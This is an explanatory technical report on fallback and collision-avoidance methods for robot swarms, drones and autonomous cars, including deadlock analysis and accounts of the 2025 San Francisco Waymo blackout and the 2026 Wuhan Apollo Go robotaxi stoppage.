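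The proof that they never collide is again by induction. Before any collision, the distance must at some moment stop being safe. At that moment, the rear car still has exactly the distance its response requires. The response therefore ends without a collision, either at a safe distance or at a standstill, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes this part of RSS, which covers movement along the lane, and proves it in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about physical systems.

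A car usually has several neighbours, and its duties towards them must not conflict. Along the lane, each duty sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer work if the front car also had to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, because a car between two others might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Robot B, between A and C, faces the same kind of conflict.

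A car responds to a sideways conflict by stopping its own sideways movement. The rule never requires a car to move away from a neighbour, because another neighbour might be on the other side. If all cars follow these rules, no two of them collide.

When another driver breaks the rules, a car must try to avoid a collision by braking or swerving, but only in ways that respect its duties towards everyone else. This may not prevent the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which cannot escape if one of them steers into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, and accept that it may still be involved in accidents caused by others.

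The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking figures. In the example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at about 6 m/s. Engineers could assume harder braking, but cars would then need larger gaps and the road would carry less traffic. To allow for the front car stopping instantly, the rear car would need the full 65 m. Since no car can know exactly how hard another can brake, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figures for everyone.

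Cars may also judge a situation differently. When a car cannot tell which route another will take, it has to respond to every possibility. When two cars are approaching a point where their routes cross, the rule treats the car closer to that point as the one in front. If one car is 20 m away and the other 20.1 m, each might believe that it is in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the order matters only while the cars are at a safe distance from each other, and that the order is obvious then. This assumes that the cars measure distances and speeds correctly. They treat sensor errors separately and recommend at least two independent systems for detecting any object.

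## How well does collision avoidance work on real drones with poor radio links?

Most methods for sharing backup plans rely on messages arriving promptly, and most of their tests took place in simulation or indoors. Outdoor tests are rare in swarm research generally. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms from the last five years of four major conferences. Only 8% reported any outdoor experiment, and 1% reported one with more than three drones.

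The survey leaves out journals, and some larger outdoor tests exist. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues flew 100 drones within a circular area 250 m across, each heading for its own series of destinations. The drones broadcast their positions, velocities and destinations several times a second and steered around one another. On average they advanced towards their destinations at 3.57 m/s, close to the 3.52 m/s in a simulation with the same settings. But the method has no safety proof. The researchers tuned their simulations so that drones occasionally came too close, to show how safety trades off against traffic flow.

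Phillips and colleagues took a method from formal verification that calculates everywhere a machine could go, and tested it outdoors with cheap radios, gusts of wind and satellite positioning that could be off by 1.5 m.

### A box for the next four seconds

The system consists of eight identical quadrotors (drones with four rotors), each built with a small computer and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone calculates a box that contains everywhere it could be in the next four seconds, given its velocity and possible measurement errors. It broadcasts the box with an expiry time. A drone discards any expired box it receives. If an unexpired box overlaps its own, the drone brakes and hovers.

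At the top speed of 10 m/s, the box stretches about 40 m ahead. The computer first overestimates the box's size, then tightens the estimate by repeating the calculation in smaller time steps. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after a millisecond of calculation but not after 50 milliseconds, so stopping the calculation early would have made the drones brake unnecessarily.

Even a precise box can cause an unnecessary stop, because it covers the whole four seconds at once. Two drones due to pass through the same spot three seconds apart would both brake. The forecast also assumes a drone roughly keeps its present velocity, so a drone that accelerates suddenly may leave its box before sending out a new one.

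### Eight drones ordered to one point

In the test, the drones flew at the same altitude within an area of 7,800 m² and tracked a target on the ground. The ground station then ordered all of them to fly to a single point, as a faulty swarm controller might. As the drones sped up, their boxes grew and soon overlapped, so the drones braked. They hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear, then went back to tracking.

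The researchers logged 140 vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with all eight drones. They report that the drones detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, an average of 3.2 seconds ahead, and that none collided. They do not report the shortest warning time.

Each drone seems to have been counted separately, since the number of attempts equals the number of vehicle flights. If the attempts were independent, 140 without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. Drones in the same flight received the same order at the same time, so the real uncertainty is larger.

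### Lost and late messages

The drones achieved this with very unreliable radios. In the first of two rounds of experiments, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. The six drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026) also avoided collisions while flying for about two hours, mostly between points on a circle 5.6 m across, but they lost only 0.2% of their messages.

Messages also arrived late. A complete check took about half a second, including 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the radio. In the first round, the worst delay was about 0.6 seconds for six of the drones but 0.9 and 1.0 seconds for the other two, although all eight had identical equipment. In the second round, the worst delays ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds. Phillips and colleagues do not explain the increase.

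They had chosen the four-second look-ahead and the half-second checking period using simulations in which every message arrived promptly. They then worked out how the two should be related to allow for lost messages. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. So a drone should have time to receive five messages before a collision.

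Let $T$ be the look-ahead, $p$ the checking period and $\tau$ the message delay. A collision enters the forecast $T$ seconds ahead. The first warning arrives after $\tau$ and the fifth arrives $4p$ later, so all five arrive in time if

$$p \ \le\ \frac{T-\tau}{4}.$$

The published formula has $T+\tau$ instead. This must be a mistake, because a longer delay cannot make it safe to check less often, and the paper's previous step gives a minus sign.

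With a look-ahead of four seconds and a period of half a second, there is time for five tries if the delay is at most two seconds. Typical delays in the first round were far shorter, but in the second round the worst delay exceeded two seconds for seven of the eight drones.

The rule also leaves no time for braking. Suppose two drones fly head-on at 10 m/s each and can brake at 5 m/s². Their boxes first meet when the drones are about 80 m apart. Together they need 20 m to stop, so they must start braking within three seconds. Five tries fit in that time only if the delay is at most one second. The first round just met this limit, but the worst delays in the second round exceeded it.

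The 99% figure applies to one drone receiving a message from the other. Both drones have to brake, and the chance that each receives at least one message in five tries is about 98%. The chance is lower if interference blocks several messages in a row.

Lost messages mattered less in this test than they would between two drones, because each of the eight converging drones could brake as soon as it heard from any of the other seven. Once all their boxes overlap, the chance that a drone misses all seven messages in one round is $0.4^7$, or about 1 in 600, compared with 40% for a drone with only one neighbour. The perfect record is therefore weaker evidence for encounters between two drones, which are likely to be more common in ordinary traffic.

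### Why the limit is not 3,968 drones

Phillips and colleagues also calculated how many drones the onboard computer could handle. Every half second, it has to compute its own drone's box, which took up to 16 milliseconds in the first round, and then decode and compare a box from every other drone, at roughly 0.12 milliseconds each. This gives a limit of 3,968 drones. In the second round, computing the box took only about 5 milliseconds, but the comparisons were slower, and the same formula gives a limit of about 630.

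The radios would fail long before either limit. If 3,968 drones shared one channel, they would send 7,936 messages a second, leaving 0.13 milliseconds for each. Eight drones sent only 16 messages a second, and 40% were lost. The researchers suggest giving each drone a fixed time slot for its messages. More capable radios use more power and would severely shorten the flights.

Better radios also lose more messages as traffic gets denser. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, fitted six drones with a type of radio developed for road vehicles and used simulations based on field tests to study denser traffic. Each drone broadcast its state and intentions ten times a second. At 50 drones per square kilometre, 82% to 85% of messages got through. This fell to 55% to 60% at 150 drones and 31% at 250.

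Sabet's drones allow for a wider range of possible positions for a neighbour when their information about it is out of date. If the predicted gap becomes too small, they take last-resort avoiding action. At 150 drones per square kilometre, changing the radio link from good to severely impaired cut the number of completed flights from 853 to 507 an hour, while last-resort actions rose from 682 to 717. A poor link can therefore trigger fallbacks by itself, most likely in crowded airspace, where fallbacks are also most likely to interfere with one another. Schildbach's robots avoid this problem by predicting one another's braking without messages, but they need sensors that can detect every neighbour.

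### Aircraft that cannot stop, and drones that wait for a person

Braking suits quadrotors because they can hover, but fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, need another fallback. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, choose an evasive manoeuvre in advance, for example a steady turn, and base the barrier function on what would happen if the aircraft flew it from now on:

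$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\ \rho\big(\hat x(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\hat x(\tau)$ is the predicted state after flying the manoeuvre for a time $\tau$, and $\rho$ is zero or more when the aircraft are at least the minimum distance apart. The margin $h$ is the lowest value of $\rho$ at any future moment. In a simulation, 20 aircraft on conflicting paths stayed at least the minimum distance apart. One version of the method works without the aircraft sharing their next commands, but each still needs the position and heading of all the others.

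A circling aircraft also needs much more room than a hovering drone. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) limits its eight fixed-wing aircraft to a turning rate of 0.5 radians per second. At 15 m/s, the tightest circle is 60 m across and takes about 13 seconds. A four-second forecast would cover less than a third of that circle, and the quadrotor test area would fit at most two such circles at one altitude.

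Even for quadrotors, braking only postpones the problem. A hovering drone drains its battery and blocks the drones behind it, which may then have to brake too. In the test, releasing the drones was simple because a false order had caused the conflict, so they could return to their original task. If two legitimate routes had crossed, an all-clear would have sent the drones back into the same conflict unless someone changed a route first.

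The operator on the ground therefore has to understand the situation before releasing any drones, and the all-clear has to reach every drone over a separate radio link. Phillips and colleagues do not report how long the drones waited. They suggest that future versions could plan a way around the conflict instead of stopping, which would also leave one operator with fewer decisions to make in a larger fleet.

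### Fallbacks at drone shows

Drone shows involve far more aircraft than most experiments, but the drones usually follow programmed paths and do not avoid one another. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes their fallbacks. A drone could hold its position, return to the launch site or land directly below. If it crossed the boundary of the show area, it turned back automatically. If it stayed outside, its motors shut down.

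The wind reached the drones' limit of 8 m/s within seconds of the launch and rose to 18.5 m/s as the swarm moved out over the water. Drones drifted out of position and collided. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached all the drones that were still connected.

These drones could hover for up to 26 minutes in suitable conditions, which would have given the pilot time to think. But holding position in the wind that had made a fallback necessary took more thrust than the motors could deliver, and most of the drones sank into the harbour while still in hold mode. The operator lost 427 of the 500.

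Recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. More than 400 drones were reporting errors, and the pilot therefore tried to recall those with the most serious errors individually. Up to ten drones reported an autopilot failure at the same time, and the pilot had never seen more than one do so. The ground station displayed the wind speed but sounded no alarm, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew about the display. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

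Radio trouble may have caused a similar accident in Sydney on 25 May 2026, in which 89 drones were lost. The operator said in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* that an unexpected change in radio frequency made the drones' positions less accurate, and that some landed automatically in response. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to complete it in late 2026.

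Operators may also decide that a fallback is riskier than carrying on. At a show in Orlando in December 2024, several of about 500 drones collided shortly after take-off, and one seriously injured a child. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot considered pausing the show but judged it safer to continue because of the steps a pause involved and the paths the drones were flying. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

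## Why does a group that avoids every collision sometimes stop moving?

Robots can satisfy every rule against collisions by staying parked. Because a safety filter doesn't require them to arrive, robots that obey it can deadlock, blocking one another at a standstill, or livelock, moving without making progress. The large groups that Sheikhi and colleagues saw alternating between crossing a circle and retreating from it were in livelock. Stronger safety guarantees don't solve the problem. Schildbach's robots always had a permissible action but still sometimes blocked one another, and *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* states that its filter does not guarantee deadlock-free progress.

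### Two robots face to face

Suppose two robots on an open floor drive straight towards each other, each with its goal behind the other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) prove in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that, with equal-share barrier filters, the robots never pass each other, even though they have plenty of room.

In their model, each robot sets its own velocity and intends to drive straight to its goal. If $D$ is the distance between the robots and $D_s$ the minimum distance, each may approach the other at a speed of at most

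$$\frac{\gamma\,(D^2-D_s^2)}{4D},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how boldly they approach. With $D_s = 1$ m and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the limit is 0.375 m/s at a distance of 2 m, about 0.05 m/s at 1.1 m, and zero at 1 m.

When the filter blocks a robot from driving forwards, it makes the robot stand still, even though it would allow the robot to move sideways at any speed. This happens because the filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the intended one. If the intended velocity is 1 m/s forwards, standing still differs from it by 1 m/s, while moving sideways at 0.5 m/s differs from it by about 1.12 m/s.

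The proof covers any two robots that start on the same line as their goals, if each robot's goal is farther away than the other robot. It holds however strongly each robot heads for its goal. If one is more aggressive, their filters intervene at different times, but neither robot ever moves sideways. The distance between them shrinks towards $D_s$, and both stop.

A small offset usually frees them. Suppose they have reached the minimum distance, but the line between them is at a small angle $\theta$ to their intended direction. Each filter cancels only the part of the velocity that points at the other robot. The remaining part carries the robot sideways, which increases the angle and leaves a larger sideways part. For robots with distant goals and an intended speed $v$,

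$$\dot\theta = \frac{2v}{D_s}\sin\theta.$$

At 1 m/s and a minimum distance of 1 m, an initial angle of 1° grows until the robots are side by side after about 2.4 seconds. Even an angle of 0.01° takes only 4.7 seconds. This fits what Grover and colleagues saw with pairs of wheeled robots, which deadlocked only if they started perfectly aligned. Sensor noise made such alignment hard to achieve, so they had to place the robots in a deadlock to test a remedy.

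An offset does not help if both robots start on the same side of the line through their goals and at the same distance from it, because they steer back towards that line and meet face to face.

### When an offset does not free a robot

Grover and colleagues show that a deadlocked robot is in a balance of forces. Its goal pulls it, and neighbours at exactly the minimum distance push it away:

$$k\,(g_i-p_i)+\tfrac12\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j)=0,\qquad \mu_{ij}\ge 0.$$

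Here $p_i$ is the robot's position, $g_i$ its goal, $k$ the strength of the pull, and $\mu_{ij}$ the strength of the push from neighbour $j$. With one such neighbour, the forces balance only if the goal lies exactly behind it, but with two, they balance if the goal lies in any direction between the two neighbours.

Deadlocks among three robots are much harder to escape. Grover and colleagues prove that three identical robots deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the opposite side. When they stop, each robot has one neighbour 30° to the left of its goal direction and another 30° to the right. A small offset still leaves the goal direction between its neighbours, so the robots stay where they are. This is probably why three real robots deadlocked in the laboratory, where someone had to intervene.

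*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) had already proved that deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, where safety is about to fail. In its escape procedure, the robots detect the standstill, rotate around one another at the minimum distance until they have swapped places, and then drive to their goals. The 2022 paper proves that this works for two robots and extends it to three in a triangle. Larger groups can get stuck in too many ways to design an escape for each. Four robots have 18 possible patterns of contact, and the paper's lower bound for ten is about two million.

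A single robot can also get stuck, at a fixed obstacle. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a controller with a strict barrier condition and a softer requirement to approach the goal. It measures progress by a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the robot sets its own velocity, it can come to rest at the obstacle's edge where the direct way to reduce $V$ leads straight into the obstacle. In symbols, $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ with $c \ge 0$. The resting point is stable, so the robot returns to it after a small disturbance, if

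$$H_V - c\,H_h > 0,$$

where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives of $V$ and $h$.

In their example, the goal is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred three units above it. They use $V = \tfrac12(6x^2+y^2)$, so the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. At the top of the obstacle $c = 3$, and the sideways entry of the matrix is $6-3=3$. A robot nudged to the side therefore comes back. If $V$ treated both directions equally, the entry would be $1-3=-2$ and the robot would slide off. (The vertical entry is negative in both cases. The theorem's condition is stricter than this example needs, because the goal's pull already holds the robot against the obstacle.)

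Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well to one side of the obstacle, failed to reach the goal. Reis and colleagues prevent this by rotating $V$ near the obstacle so the pull never points straight into it. They prove that no resting points remain on the edge of a convex obstacle, but their analysis covers only one robot.

### Random pushes and keeping right

Escaping a deadlock often requires symmetry breaking, for which TCAS II uses transponder addresses. Robots without addresses or messages can use random pushes.

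Suppose each of two facing robots picks left or right at random. Half the time, both pick their own left or both pick their own right, and they pass. Otherwise, they move to the same side of the room and still face each other. After five independent attempts, they have about a 3% chance of still being blocked. If six robots all had to go the same way round a circle, one attempt in 32 would succeed.

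Grover and colleagues reject random pushes because the filter that caused the deadlock resumes afterwards and may cause another. In the group of three, a random change to the intended direction has no effect until it exceeds 30°. A push added after the filter moves the robots, but it can bring them closer together than the safety distance allows.

A keep-right convention resolves the head-on case immediately. The robots don't need to exchange messages, but they need space on the right and must follow the same convention. *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) warns that different aircraft may follow incompatible preset rules. Keeping right also doesn't determine which of two robots should enter a crossing first.

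Robots that can communicate may use a planner to resolve a deadlock. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots normally steer themselves. When they detect a deadlock, a planner computes a short joint plan for the robots involved, which they carry out in sync before steering themselves again.

### Taking turns

A fixed ranking is the simplest way to decide which robot goes first, but a robot near the bottom may never get its turn. If it needs four seconds to cross a lane and a higher-ranked robot passes every three seconds, it will wait forever while the others keep moving.

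*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) avoids this standstill by lowering an agent's priority after it reaches a goal. The agents move on a grid and share the next few steps of their plans with nearby agents. If two plans conflict, the lower-priority agent searches for a route that avoids the planned positions of higher-priority agents. If it finds none, it takes the shortest way to a free cell and may push any agent except the highest-priority one along by one step.

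In each pair of agents, each agent keeps a flag for the other. When agent A reaches a goal after being in contact with B, A raises its flag for B and must give way to B until B has also reached a goal. They then lower both flags and return to their original order of priority. A therefore cannot keep reaching goals while blocking B from reaching its own.

Raju and colleagues conclude that every agent eventually gets the highest priority, which rules out livelock. They calculate that if $n$ agents share the next $\ell$ steps of their plans, each agent reaches its goal within $n^2\ell$ steps. For 50 agents sharing three steps, the limit is 7,500 steps, so the guarantee alone does not ensure that agents arrive quickly.

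However, their definition of priority seems to allow a circular ranking. Suppose agent A originally ranks above C, and C above B. A finishes a goal after contact with B, so B now ranks above A. If C then arrives without having met either, it still ranks below A and above B. Each agent now has another above it, so the argument that one agent always has the highest priority no longer works.

The proof also assumes that agents can wait in place and that the grid stays connected if any one link closes. This excludes dead-end corridors, where two agents facing each other could not swap places. In tests with 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, each agent found a new route within a few seconds of detecting a possible collision. Computing a central program in advance became impractical beyond four agents on a 5-by-5 grid.

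### Choosing a side by watching the other aircraft

Fixed-wing aircraft can block each other without stopping. Qi and colleagues describe two aircraft on crossing paths whose safety filters turn them in mirror-image directions. The aircraft then fly side by side for some time, each keeping the other from crossing. To resolve this, both must pass on their own left or both on their own right.

Qi and colleagues give each aircraft a number $z_i$ that represents its preferred side, positive for right and negative for left. It changes according to

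$$\dot z_i = -d\,z_i + u_i\tanh(\alpha z_i+\gamma z_j+b_i).$$

The first term returns the preference to neutral. The second term strengthens it and, because $\gamma$ is positive, pulls it towards the other aircraft's preference $z_j$. An operator can set $b_i$ to favour one side. The attention $u_i$ is zero while the intended course is safe. Otherwise, it is largest when the direction to the other aircraft stays constant, which indicates blocking.

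If $b_i$ is zero and both aircraft have the same attention $u$, the neutral state becomes unstable when $u(\alpha+\gamma) > d$. Any slight shared preference then grows until both aircraft clearly favour the same side. This process of mutual influence is called opinion dynamics. The preference changes only the intended heading, which still goes through the safety filter.

The aircraft exchange no messages. Each estimates the other's preference from how far the other's nose points to one side of the direct line between them, so each still needs a clear view of the other's heading.

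In 200 simulated encounters, no aircraft became blocked and all kept the safe distance. Flying time fell by 19.7% on average, but the researchers chose destinations in areas prone to blocking, so ordinary traffic would gain less. In a symmetrical encounter, random noise determined which side the aircraft passed on. When the researchers preset one aircraft to pass on the right, the other adapted.

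The proof covers only two aircraft and assumes that each knows the other's preference. Qi and colleagues have not yet analysed how the method behaves when the aircraft estimate each other's preferences. They simulated eight aircraft, but each met only one other at a time.

### Guaranteeing progress as well as safety

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, October 2026) proves that a group of robots of any finite size can avoid collisions and keep making progress without messages or preset priorities. The robots stay on their planned paths and change only their speed. When two paths cross, each robot estimates when both would enter and leave the shared stretch. If those times overlap, the robot due to arrive first tends to speed up and the other to slow down. As in the aircraft method, feedback amplifies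 a small difference once the conflict is serious enough. The resulting order contains no circle of robots each waiting for the next, so at least one can always proceed.

The proof requires that every robot use the method, detect others early enough and respond quickly enough, and that no two robots meet head-on. The shared stretch begins $d/\sin\alpha$ before the crossing point, where $d$ is the safe distance and $\alpha$ is the angle between the paths. This distance is $d$ at 90°, $2d$ at 30° and infinite for robots that meet head-on. Changing speed cannot help those robots, so a separate planner has to give at least one of them a new path.

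Sinhmar and colleagues simulated 50 scenarios for each of five group sizes, from 4 to 32 robots. With their method, every robot reached its goal without a safety violation in all 250 runs, while the existing methods they tested had lower success rates. They also ran six real robots, using cameras to track their positions. In two trials whose starting positions differed by at most 2.5 cm per robot, the same robot crossed first in one and last in the other. Small differences in position are therefore enough to determine a crossing order, but operators cannot easily predict what that order will be.

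*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) describes a method that gives operators more influence over the crossing order. A central controller sets the accelerations of robots that approach one crossing along fixed corridors. A table of numbers specifies how strongly each robot should yield to each of the others, but the controller can depart from these preferences, as it could not with a strict ranking. The paper proves that the robots cannot all stop before one has crossed, provided that each would accelerate from a standstill if left alone and that all the others favour one particular robot. It does not prove that every robot behind that one also gets through.

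The simulation included only two robots. When the one with priority stopped 10 m before the centre of the crossing, the other went first. If the robot with priority fails inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge. This is safe, but the crossing stays blocked until someone removes the failed robot.

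## What happens when a whole robotaxi fleet stops at once?

Robotaxi companies run hundreds of driverless cars on public streets, where a stopped car can block traffic. A company's cars all rely on the same software and remote staff, so many of them can stop at once.

### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a self-driving car enters when it cannot continue its trip. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system among the reasons for entering it. Kröger and Brettin (2026) collected nearly 30 reasons in *Automated vehicles*, including sudden ice, a lost radio link and passengers who interfere with the car.

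"Minimal" means the least risk possible in the situation, which may still be considerable. Kröger and Brettin point out that the condition is not necessarily a safe state. In a 2022 essay for Stanford Law School's CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the term ambiguous. A car on the hard shoulder and a car in the middle lane might both satisfy it. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different failures. For example, a car that has lost one camera might still reach a car park, while one with failing steering would have to stop immediately.

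Once the fallback has stopped a car, the car stays put until something releases it. Under European Union rules, it may move again only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how to return a stopped car to traffic. The operator has to understand the scene through the car's cameras, check that the problem is over, and approve or devise a manoeuvre, possibly for several cars at once. Kröger and Brettin expect errors, partly because operators have to start this work suddenly after long periods with little to do.

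A car may also stop because it is unsure what to do and is waiting for advice. At Waymo, remote assistants give this advice. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they signal the safest action without taking control of the car, which normally carries on. Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown* quotes Waymo as saying that they can, for example, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path.

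A car that waits like this in a live lane may not have reached a minimal risk condition. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the car pauses where a human driver would not, its system may belong in a lower category of automation that still depends on a person as the fallback.

### Why many cars can stop together

For a single car, stopping is usually sensible. Other drivers can go around it, and an assistant is probably free to help. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, where each car stops for six minutes once every 100 hours, one car is stopped at any moment on average. If the stops are independent, the chance that ten or more cars are stopped at once is about one in nine million.

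A power cut, a storm or a failed server affects many cars at once, so the calculation no longer applies. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stopped cars that obstructed others. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens, since it includes only incidents that became public.

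### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

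Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks an assistant to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller outages.

For the first few hours they worked again. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, adding to the congestion. At a later hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at dark signals. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, told the cars to pull over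 and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed most service the next day.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests they could usually handle such an intersection. But we can learn little from that count about the obstruction, because a car doesn't add to it while blocking an intersection.

A better measure is the number of stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. Waymo first claimed that this figure was confidential, then disclosed 1,593 such stops in the affected area. The 829 cars averaged almost two stops each, though SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA. Waymo points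 out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted. An average of about five cars would have been standing still at any time between noon and 11 pm if each stop had lasted two minutes, or 72 if the stops had averaged 30 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per car.

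City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA found that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

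Experts initially suspected that the outage had disabled mobile networks, cutting the cars off from the assistants. Waymo later said that too many requests had arrived at once. This explanation fits the long waits on its hotline, but it comes from the company itself.

### How fast a queue grows

Waymo hasn't published its staffing, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car asks once an hour, about eight assistants are busy on average and almost no car has to wait.

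Now suppose each car asks ten times an hour. Requests arrive at 10,000 an hour, so the backlog grows by 7,600 an hour. After 15 minutes, 1,900 requests are waiting, and the last will wait over 47 minutes for an answer.

This simple count assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. If a waiting car stands still and asks nothing more, the queue can't exceed the number of cars. Let $S$ be the number of cars standing still, $r$ the hourly requests from each moving car, and $C$ the hourly answers. Once the assistants are fully occupied, the queue stops growing when

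$$r\,(1000-S)=C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = 1000-\frac{C}{r}.$$

With $r = 10$ and $C = 2{,}400$, the queue levels off at 760 standing cars, each waiting about 19 minutes. About 430 cars are standing after five minutes and about 700 after 15 minutes. If requests then return to one per car per hour, the queue takes another 24 minutes to clear.

The real queue may be worse, because cars also block one another. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout, and suggested that companies may have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. If an assistant clears a car to go while another robotaxi is blocking it, the car can't move and may need a new answer once the way is free. If half of all answers are wasted like this, the assistants give only 1,200 useful answers an hour.

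| Invented case | Useful answers per hour | Requests per moving car per hour | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants | 2,400 | 10 | 760 | 19 minutes |
| Half of the answers are wasted | 1,200 | 10 | 880 | 44 minutes |
| 40 assistants | 4,800 | 10 | 520 | 6.5 minutes |
| 20 assistants, cars ask less often | 2,400 | 4 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 40 assistants, cars ask less often | 4,800 | 4 | About 33 | About half a minute |

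Doubling the staff or cutting requests by 60% still leaves hundreds of cars stopped, but doing both almost eliminates the queue because the assistants can then answer requests faster than they arrive.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The cars in San Francisco stopped one after another as they reached dark traffic signals. In Wuhan, China, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped almost simultaneously.

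Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 pm on 31 March. According to the police statement in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), cars had stopped on major roads and elevated expressways, and nobody was injured. A traffic police officer said in a video published by a news outlet that at least 100 cars had stopped. The police named a system failure as the preliminary cause, and Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported on 1 April that the investigation was continuing.

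Press reports give more detail than the police did. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger said that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road and that customer service did not answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system, and that their driving software had not failed. The voice message fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Baidu had not commented publicly when the article appeared.

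The passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. This suggests the car could still drive but could not start the manoeuvre on its own. Zhu argued that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in live lanes. If he is right about the cause, the cars could not reach a safe place without the central system, which they had lost.

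Stopping in a fast lane also creates a collision risk that stopping at a city intersection mostly avoids. Wang mentions online videos of cars being hit from behind, and The Next Web (2026) describes a clip that appears to show a collision on a highway. Some passengers stayed in their cars for up to two hours because they were afraid to step out into traffic.

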